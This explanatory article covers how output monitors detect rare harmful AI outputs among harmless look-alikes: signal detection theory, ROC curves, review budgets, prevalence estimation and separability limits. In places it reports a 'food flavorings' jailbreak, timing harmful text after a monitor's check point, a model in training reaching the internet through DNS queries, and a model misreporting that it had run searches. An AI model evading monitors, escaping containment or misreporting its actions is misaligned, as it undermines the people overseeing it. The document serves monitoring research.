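# Detecting rare harmful AI outputs among similar harmless ones

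## What an output monitor does and how its accuracy is measured

An output monitor is an automated system that scores an AI model's outputs for harm. It may be a classifier trained specifically for this task, a probe (a very small classifier that works on the internal activations of the model producing the text), or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Developers use monitors because safety training does not prevent every harmful answer and people cannot read millions of conversations. Nearly all the outputs a monitor scores are harmless, but some harmless outputs closely resemble harmful ones in wording, topic or form. These look-alikes are called hard negatives in machine learning.

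Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the rule that Claude, the company's model, should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Answers to both kinds of request might mention reagents, solvents, heating and yield, so a filter that looked for suspicious words would flag both. But the homework answer could explain why a type of reaction runs faster in one solvent than in another, while the other could give the steps for producing a nerve agent in order. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which describes a monitor with openly available weights, distinguishes such answers by how specific and usable the instructions are and by the direction of intent. Both kinds of answer can even occur in one reply, as when a response to a harmless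 question about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

### What the monitor reads, and when

A monitor usually reads at least one reply at a time. HaloGuard scores only the reply but takes the user's prompt as context, since "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmful or harmless depending on the question. Some harmful replies are almost impossible to recognise without the prompt. Attackers testing Anthropic's earlier system got a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, and the output looked harmless to a classifier that saw nothing else.

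Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the combined one, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the second rate rests on only two vulnerabilities, but the food-flavorings attack shows why context should help.

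An agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and using software, leaves a much longer record. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model-based reviewer examines an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use with the same context the agent had when it acted. A second, investigative agent can read the whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts monitors by when they decide. A classifier that sees only the prompt has to reject any prompt that could lead some model to produce harm. One that waits for the finished reply has the most evidence, but it either delays the reply or decides after the user has read it. Streaming monitors score the text as it appears, so they have to judge fragments. For example, "To synthesise this compound, you would first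 need" could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a procedure. An attacker who knows when a monitor checks the text can put the harmful part after that point.

### From a score to a flag

A monitor gives each output a score, often a probability of harm, and flags the output if the score is above a threshold. A streaming monitor scores every token (a word or piece of a word), so it also needs a rule for combining the scores. HaloGuard, for example, flags a reply as soon as one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70, and the flag then stays on.

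Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spurious spike would not cause a whole text to be flagged. Lenin and colleagues object that rules based on long runs or averages cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and that this weakness does not show up on ordinary benchmarks because they contain few such answers. The objection probably matters less for weapons instructions, which need some length to be useful, than for harms that fit in a word or two.

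When a monitor flags a reply, the application can stop it, replace the rest of it, let it finish and send it to a reviewer, or pass the case to a monitor that uses more computation. In Anthropic's system, a lightweight probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The combined score leads to refusal of 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computation, but one from the final stage means refusing a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's question.

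OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring the company's internal agents: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. In September 2026, a model in training used DNS queries, the lookups that translate web addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Diario TI reports that the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

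### Four outcomes and four rates

Every judgement ends in one of four ways. A hit is a harmful output that the monitor flags, and a miss is a harmful output that it passes. A false alarm is a harmless output that it flags. A correct rejection is a harmless output that it passes. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
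| Harmful | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all screened outputs that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The hit rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
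- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This monitor wrongly flags only one in 20 harmless outputs, but three of every four alerts are false because there are 49 times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the monitor is right 94.7% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

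In its summary, Anthropic describes its 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries that the system refused. The second definition is a flag rate, which counts both correct flags and false alarms. The two rates are nearly equal when harm is very rare, but a flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

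Reviewing alerts shows a team the monitor's precision but not its hit rate, because nobody looks at the harmful outputs it missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. A team can partly remedy this by reviewing a sample of what the monitor passed. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

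### Signal detection theory

The hit rate and the false-positive rate both rise when a team lowers the threshold, so neither alone shows how good a monitor is. Both rates depend on how far apart the monitor scores harmful and harmless items and on how high a score it requires before it flags one. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed by the mid-1950s, separates these two factors. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for any task in which someone must tell two types of stimulus apart.

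The simplest model assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful outputs form two bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve further to the right. The curves overlap, and look-alikes lie in the overlap. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the harmless average, the harmful average is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the separability of the two groups. With a threshold at t, the false-positive rate is the fraction of the harmless curve's area to the right of t, and the hit rate is the corresponding fraction for the harmful curve.

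To get back from rates to distances, the theory uses the function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Under the bell-curve assumption z(hit rate) equals d′ − t, and z(false-positive rate) equals −t. Subtracting the second from the first removes t:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

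Adding them and taking minus one half gives t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. This is the criterion, c:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

A positive c means a cautious monitor that needs strong evidence before it flags, and a negative c means one that flags readily. For the monitor in the table, d′ = 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.49 and c = −½(0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40. Now move the threshold and leave the monitor otherwise alone:

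| Threshold (t) | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c | Hits among 20 | False alarms among 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 50% | 0.6% | 2.49 | 1.24 | 10 | about 6 |
| 1.64 | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 16 | 49 |
| 0.84 | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 19 | 196 |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches three more harmful outputs but also raises 147 more false alarms. The monitor is no better at distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones. Only a larger d′ would let it catch more harmful outputs without raising more false alarms.

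The same calculation can show whether a change to a model has made it better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones or only more likely to flag or refuse them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals, counting an explicit refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mainly changed how readily the models refused and had less effect on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Refusing is a different task from monitoring, but anyone who rewords a monitor's instructions and sees the hit rate rise should compute d′ before concluding that the monitor has become better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

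When a monitor catches every harmful item in a test, d′ has no finite value because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of harmful items, and does the same for false alarms and harmless items. A perfect 20 out of 20 then counts as 20.5/21, which has a z of 1.98, while a perfect 200 out of 200 has a z of 2.81. This means d′ partly reflects the size of the test when scores are perfect.

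The assumption of equal widths is a more serious weakness. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three language models through 168,000 trials of factual discrimination and found unequal widths in all three. He also tested whether changing temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, would shift only the criterion, and found that it changed the models' ability to discriminate as well. The models were judging facts, not harm, but there is little reason to expect a harm monitor's scores to fit the assumption any better.

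Unequal widths matter most when a team measures d′ at a loose threshold and then runs the monitor at a strict one. For example, if harmful scores spread twice as widely as harmless ones and their average is 3 harmless standard deviations higher, the monitor catches 86% of harmful outputs at a false-positive rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.92. From that d′, the equal-width formula predicts a hit rate of 12% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 48%. If the harmless scores spread more widely instead, the monitor catches less than the formula predicts. It is safer to measure the hit rate at the threshold the monitor will use.

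### The ROC curve and its area

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The three rows of the threshold table are three points on one ROC curve. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line. The better the monitor, the further its curve bends towards the top left corner, where a monitor would catch every harmful output and raise no false alarms.

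The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes this in one number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. When the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, AUROC can be converted to separability, d′. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models tell AI-written text from human text, uses the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). The example monitor's d′ of 2.49 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96.

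AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because the hit rate is calculated only from harmful outputs and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. If harmless traffic grows a hundredfold and keeps the same mix, false alarms and correct rejections both grow a hundredfold, so the false-positive rate stays the same. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors on test sets with different proportions of harmful outputs, but a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still have very poor precision. With 20 harmful outputs among 100,000, the example monitor would still have an AUROC of 0.96, but at its middle threshold only about one alert in 300 would be for a harmful output.

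AUROC also takes into account thresholds that nobody would use. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the example monitor would catch only 27% of harmful outputs, even though its AUROC is 0.96.

### Two kinds of load

A monitor with "too much to read" can have a high screening volume, which is the total number of outputs it must judge in a period, or many items per call, which is the number of separate items it reads together before it answers. HaloGuard can moderate 64 replies at once on one high-end chip, but it scores each reply separately, so the 64 replies add to its volume and it still has one item per call. A reviewer that reads 200 of an agent's actions and returns a single verdict has 200 items per call, even if it does this only once a day.

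Volume leaves d′ alone. A classifier does not tire, and its millionth judgement is as good as its first. The damage comes afterwards: at a fixed false-positive rate, twice the traffic brings twice the false alarms, and a team with a limited review budget must then raise the threshold and accept more misses, or leave alerts unread. (Human reviewers have a further difficulty, the low-prevalence effect, which makes them miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.)

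Putting more items in each call can reduce d′. One harmful action among 199 ordinary ones has to shift the score of the whole record, and if the shift is small, the harmful record scores much like a harmless one. Changing the threshold can't recover the lost separability. Scoring each action separately may restore it, but the monitor then makes 200 judgements instead of one, each with its own chance of a false alarm, and it can lose the context that shows what "food flavorings" stands for.

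## Working out how many harmful outputs will be caught within a review budget

Before deploying a monitor, a team needs to know how many alerts it will raise and how many of them will be real. Both numbers follow from the screening volume, the prevalence of harm, the hit rate and the false-positive rate. If p is the prevalence, the harmful outputs that the monitor flags make up p × hit rate of all traffic, and the harmless outputs that it flags make up (1 − p) × false-positive rate. Precision is therefore:

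precision = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 90 harmful outputs and misses 10. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90/10,090, or 0.9%, so reviewers would open about 112 alerts for each harmful output they found. At two minutes an alert, reviewing every alert would take 336 hours a day, which is the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

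Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful outputs, its precision would rise only slightly, to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 8.3%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless output in 110,000.

### Where the false alarms come from

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average over kinds of harmless output that a monitor may flag at very different rates. Suppose 1% of 10 million harmless outputs a day are look-alikes, such as answers to chemistry homework, and the monitor flags 8% of them but only 0.02% of the rest. The 100,000 look-alikes then produce 8,000 false alarms and the other 9.9 million outputs produce 1,980, so look-alikes cause about four fifths of the total. Halving the flag rate on look-alikes would spare reviewers 4,000 alerts a day, about twice as many as eliminating all false alarms on the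 other outputs.

A team that tested this monitor on only one kind of conversation would misjudge how many alerts to expect. It would measure a false-positive rate of 0.02% on ordinary conversations and plan for 2,000 alerts a day, or measure 8% on look-alikes and plan for 800,000. The real rate depends on the share of look-alikes, so it can change even if the monitor doesn't. If a new school term doubled that share to 2%, false alarms would rise to about 18,000 a day.

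### What published alert rates reveal

The monitoring figures AI companies published in 2026 are mostly rates, so readers have to work out the workloads themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and this rate and the computation they required limited how practical the system was. At 10 million exchanges a day, 0.38% would be 38,000 refusals a day, while the newer system's 0.05% would be 5,000.

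A flag rate also limits precision. A monitor cannot catch more harmful outputs than there are, so its precision cannot exceed the prevalence divided by the flag rate. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and a system refused 0.05% of traffic, at most 2% of its refusals could be correct. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the limit would be 20%. Nobody outside the company can tell which limit is closer to the real one without knowing the prevalence.

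### Why more traffic means a lower hit rate

Most teams cannot read 10,000 alerts a day. Suppose the reviewers can handle 100 false alarms, and the monitor has a separability d′ of 4 with bell-shaped scores of equal width. The team then has to set the threshold t so that the false-positive rate is 100 divided by the number of harmless outputs. With one output in 100,000 harmful, the results are:

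| Outputs a day | False-positive rate allowed | Threshold (t) | Hit rate | Harmful outputs | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% | 10 | 6 |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 4.26 | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 4.75 | 23% | 1,000 | 226 |

For each tenfold increase in traffic, the team has to raise the threshold by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. At 10,000 outputs, the threshold is well below the harmful outputs' average score of 4, so the monitor catches nearly all of them. At about 3 million outputs, the threshold reaches 4 and the monitor misses half of the harmful outputs, and at higher volumes it misses most of them.

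As traffic grows, reviewers catch more harmful outputs because there are more to catch, but the number missed grows faster. The table counts only false alarms against the budget, which makes the results look better than they would if every alert counted. If reviewers could open only 100 alerts of any kind, they could find at most 100 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in the last row, even with a perfect monitor.

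A team could keep the hit rate at 95% by letting the review budget grow with traffic, but at 100 million outputs this would mean a million false alarms a day. It could instead improve the monitor, whose d′ would need to be about 6.4.

### Why the bell curve may be too optimistic

At high volumes, the calculation depends on the far tail of the harmless scores. The threshold for 10 million outputs is 4.3 standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmless scores were normally distributed, one in 100,000 would be above that threshold. A test on 10,000 harmless outputs would probably show no false alarms there, so a team might estimate the false alarm rate by extending a fitted normal curve beyond its data. If the real tail is heavier than the curve's, more harmless outputs will score above the threshold than the curve predicts.

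Look-alikes are one reason to expect a heavier tail. In the example above, the monitor flags 0.02% of ordinary harmless outputs, 8% of look-alikes and 90% of harmful outputs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, raising the threshold until only 100 false alarms remain lowers the hit rate from 90% to 34%, and nearly all the remaining false alarms are look-alikes. A single bell curve for all harmless outputs, fitted to the same starting hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 0.1%, would have predicted a hit rate of 54%.

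Language models' activations may be another reason. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) cites earlier findings that these activations are heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers. A probe calculates its scores from such activations, so the scores may have heavy tails too.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small language models would choose particular tokens, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then read the probability off the tail. It did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The study covered token choices, not harm scores, but it is still a reason to measure the false-positive rate near the intended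 threshold on as much harmless traffic as possible, instead of extrapolating it from a fitted curve. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a team would need to run the monitor on about a million harmless outputs to see ten false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A review budget tells a team what it can afford to read, but it doesn't show whether the budget is the right size. For that the team has to compare the cost of a miss with the cost of a false alarm. Let P be the probability that an output with a given score is harmful. Passing the output has an expected cost of P × cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm. The team should flag it when passing costs more, which is when

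P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any output with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

P has to be the probability that an output is harmful in real traffic, which a classifier's score usually isn't. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives an output a score of 0.99. In the training mix, the odds that this output is harmful would be 99 to 1. In traffic with one harmful output per 100,000, the odds are about 100,000 times lower, or roughly 1 to 1,000, so the output is only just worth flagging.

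With equal-width bell curves, the rule gives the threshold directly. The harmful curve is exp(d′t − d′²/2) times as high as the harmless one at score t. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that an output with that score is harmful. Setting those odds equal to the cost ratio and solving for t gives:

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

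For 10 million outputs with 100 harmful ones and a d′ of 4, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold (t) | Hit rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.58 | 92% | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 80% | 8,100 |
| 100 | 3.73 | 61% | 970 |
| 12 | 4.26 | 40% | 100 |

A team that stops at 100 false alarms a day is therefore acting as if missing a harmful output were only about 12 times as bad as wasting a review. Few people would accept that ratio for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. If a miss is actually 1,000 times as bad, the team should review about 8,000 more false alarms a day to catch another 40 harmful outputs, an average of 200 false alarms for each one caught.

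How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the flag. More false alarms are acceptable at an early stage that only passes outputs on for a closer look. OpenAI, for example, tunes its first-stage probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, NDTV Profit reports. Some misses are also more serious than others, so a team that monitors for several kinds of harm should probably set a separate threshold for each.

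### When to rank alerts instead

With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts rises and falls with traffic. A team can keep the number constant by sorting each day's outputs by score and reviewing the highest-scoring ones first until the review budget runs out.

If traffic doubles for a day, the monitor with a d′ of 4 and a threshold set for 100 false alarms in 10 million outputs will raise about 200. Reviewers who read the alerts in order of arrival will get through half of them, and the share of harmful outputs they find will fall from 40% to 20%. If they read the highest-scoring alerts first, they will find 34%, because the alerts they don't reach will be the ones with the lowest scores. If traffic halves, reviewers using the fixed threshold will still find 40% and have half their time left over. If they instead review outputs in order of score until their time runs out, they will find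 46%.

Ranking works best when the review budget is fixed and decisions can wait until a batch is complete. Only the order of the scores has to be right, so the team doesn't have to convert them into true probabilities. But if some harms are much worse than others, the team should rank outputs by probability times severity, which does require true probabilities.

A monitor that stops outputs while the user waits needs a fixed cut-off score, because it can't rank an output against later ones. Ranking can also hide a sudden rise in harmful outputs, since reviewers open the same number of alerts whether a day has 100 harmful outputs or 1,000. A team that ranks its alerts should still count how many outputs pass some fixed score each day.

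### Estimating prevalence when harm is too rare to count

A team can predict its workload without knowing the prevalence. In the original example, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day whether 10 or 1,000 outputs are harmful. But precision would be 0.09% with 10 harmful outputs and 8.3% with 1,000, and the cost-based threshold would also change.

#### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate the prevalence of harmful outputs is to judge a random sample and count the harmful ones. The estimate's relative error is about one divided by the square root of that count, so an estimate accurate to within 10% requires finding about 100 harmful outputs. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to judge about 10 million to find that many. If they find none in n outputs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the prevalence is below about 3/n.

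Small samples therefore reveal little about rare harm. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. A 0.2% sample of 10 million outputs would contain 20,000. If one in 100,000 outputs were harmful, the sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one harmful output.

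People cannot judge millions of outputs, so a model usually does the grading, and its false alarms can swamp the count. In principle the team can correct for them by rearranging the terms of the precision formula:

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

In the running example, the flag rate is 0.1009%, and the formula gives the correct prevalence when it subtracts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the team had measured the false-positive rate as 0.101%, the formula would give a prevalence below zero. The correction is useless when harm is this rare, so people have to confirm the flags, or at least a random sample of them.

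Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI show in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* what plain sampling can achieve with a large company's data. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how a new model would behave, they cut off each old conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used a model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

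The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the team later measured in production. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, and better engineering could reduce those differences.

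Rarity is harder to overcome. The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000, three times the prevalence in the running example. They note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

Compared with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, the simulation was also more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did better where rates had changed by at least half. A team that already measures prevalence can reasonably start from its last figure, but it should keep measuring because rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

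#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample, then weights each sampled item to correct the estimate. Suppose one in 100,000 outputs in real traffic is harmful, and a team samples so that each harmful output is 10,000 times more likely to appear. About 100 of 1,000 sampled outputs will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/10,000, so together they count as 0.01 outputs, and dividing by 1,000 gives the real rate of one in 100,000. In general, an item's weight is its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the altered one.

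Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods 65,536 model calls and compared the results with counts from 4.3 billion calls. Plain sampling would almost never have produced the target tokens within that budget. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates of the methods they tried. But they studied models of one to four layers, single-token outputs and artificial prompts whose tokens were independent. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody has for real users' prompts.

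The search can also fail to find any input that works, which makes the estimate zero. Parulekar and Liu note that this often happens for the rarest tokens. Their method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in 100,000 can be split into five steps of one in ten. Whether their method beat the best competing one depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. The competing method tended to overestimate, which is safer when a team is checking for catastrophic harm but wastes review time when reviewers are scarce.

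In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar staged search that needs only a model's replies. They estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as deployment rates.

#### Tail risk for a given prompt

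*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole replies to estimate how often a model would answer a given prompt harmfully if someone sent it many times. To make harmful replies common, the researchers add a vector to the model's activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then sample from this altered model and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

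In tests on 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 plain samples would contain an average of 0.05 harmful replies. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The altered model must also be able to produce any reply the original could, or some harmful replies will never appear in the sample.

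It is difficult to extend an estimate from one prompt to a whole service, because prevalence is the average of these probabilities over everything users send. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly alter the probability. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated a probability of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase. A team would need estimates for many prompts, weighted by how often users send each kind.

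The worst prompt sometimes matters more than the average one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts the worst prompt's risk from the highest risks in a test set. If 99.9% of prompts have a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts reaches that level is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

#### Extrapolating from an altered model

A team can also blend the original model with a version that rarely refuses, measure how often several blends produce harmful outputs, and extend the trend to the original. For example, if the harmful rate is 10% when the original has 50% of the weight, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 90%, a straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives about 0.03% at full weight. This assumes that the same line continues up to full weight, where the team can't measure the rate.

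On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies and beat importance sampling. The test measured how well each method separated prompts that the model would answer harmfully at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. This is good evidence that extrapolation can rank prompts by risk, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. The estimate can also be far too low if the original model's rare failures differ from the altered model's common ones, because blending in more of the altered model will not make the original model's failures more frequent.

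## How similarity to harmless outputs limits detection

How well a monitor separates harmful outputs from harmless ones depends on how similar the harmless ones are to the harmful ones. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 90% of harmful outputs, 8% of harmless look-alikes and 0.02% of other harmless outputs. If each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, harmful outputs score on average 4.8 standard deviations above other harmless outputs but only 2.7 above look-alikes. Under the same assumption, raising the threshold until the monitor flagged only 1% of look-alikes would cut the share of harmful outputs it catches from 90% to 64%.

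At a false-positive rate of 1% on look-alikes, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score, and the hit rate falls quickly as the two curves move together:

| Separability from look-alikes (d′) | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false positives | Hit rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |

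To catch 95% of harmful outputs at a d′ of 2, a monitor would have to flag 36% of harmless look-alikes. On a service that produces 100,000 look-alikes a day, that would be 36,000 false alarms a day.

### The best that any monitor can do

The table assumes bell-shaped scores. A more general limit depends only on how much harmful and harmless material differ in what the monitor reads. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of harmful material and P₀ that of harmless material. Any monitor flags some set F of possible texts, so its hit rate is P₁(F) and its false-positive rate is P₀(F). The total-variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two that any choice of F can give:

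TV = maximum over F of [P₁(F) − P₀(F)]

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. It limits balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless outputs that the monitor passes. The proof takes one line:

balanced accuracy = ½[P₁(F) + 1 − P₀(F)] = ½ + ½[P₁(F) − P₀(F)] ≤ ½ + ½TV

A monitor that decides some cases at random can't exceed the limit either, because its balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of non-random monitors, none of which exceeds it. A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly the texts that are more probable among harmful outputs than among harmless ones.

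Suppose a monitor can distinguish only three kinds of text: procedures, explanations and warnings. Harmful outputs are 60% procedures, 30% explanations and 10% warnings. Harmless outputs are 20% procedures, 30% explanations and 50% warnings. The total variation distance (TV) between these two distributions is 0.4, so no such monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 70%. Flagging every procedure achieves this, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A larger model could do better only if it could distinguish more kinds of text.

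The limit also changes with what the monitor reads. Adding the prompt can raise TV, as the "food flavorings" attack shows.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless outputs in real traffic. A monitor's results give only a minimum. For example, if a monitor catches 64% of harmful outputs at a 1% false positive rate, TV is at least 0.63. A poor result doesn't prove that the outputs are inseparable, because a better monitor might separate them.

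### Why the limit is loose for rare harm

A detector's hit rate can't exceed its false-positive rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of harmful and harmless outputs. For two bell curves of equal width, TV is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d′ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 1, TV is 0.38, so the bound allows a hit rate of up to 39% at 1% false positives, but the best possible test reaches only 9%.

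That 9% is the best possible, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any false-positive rate, the rule with the highest hit rate flags the outputs for which P₁ is largest relative to P₀. With equal-width bell curves, the ratio P₁/P₀ rises with the score, so the best rule is to flag every output that scores above a threshold. A threshold reaches the total-variation limit only when it lies midway between the two averages. At a d′ of 1, a monitor using that midway threshold would catch 69% of harmful outputs and flag 31% of harmless ones, or about 3 million false alarms in 10 million outputs.

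TV measures how far apart the shares of harmful and harmless outputs flagged can be, but precision depends on the ratio of those shares. In the example with three kinds of text, procedures are three times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones, and no other kind of text has a higher ratio. A team that could accept only a 1% false-positive rate could flag only one procedure in 20. It would catch 3% of harmful outputs, although the TV limit would permit 41%.

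If one output in 100,000 were harmful and a monitor flagged harmful outputs at about three times the rate of harmless ones, only about one flag in 33,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag harmful outputs at about 100,000 times the rate of harmless ones. A low total variation distance between harmful and harmless outputs can therefore show that a monitor will fail, but a high distance doesn't show that it will work at the low false-positive rates that rare harm requires.

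### A test in which the limit is known

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how close language models come to the limit on a task where TV could be set exactly. In each case, a customer of a shared service asks the assistant for a personal detail, and the assistant gives a value. The monitor must decide whether the value is that customer's own or leaked from another customer's record.

Xu used 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest version, the program picked two of the four and chose at random, with equal odds, which was the user's and which was the other customer's. Leaked values then had exactly the same distribution as correct ones, so TV was 0 and no monitor could do better than chance. To make some leaks detectable, Xu took their values from the wrong kind of record, so the assistant might give a blood type as a delivery address. If a share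 λ of leaks are of this kind, TV equals λ and the limit is ½ + ½λ.

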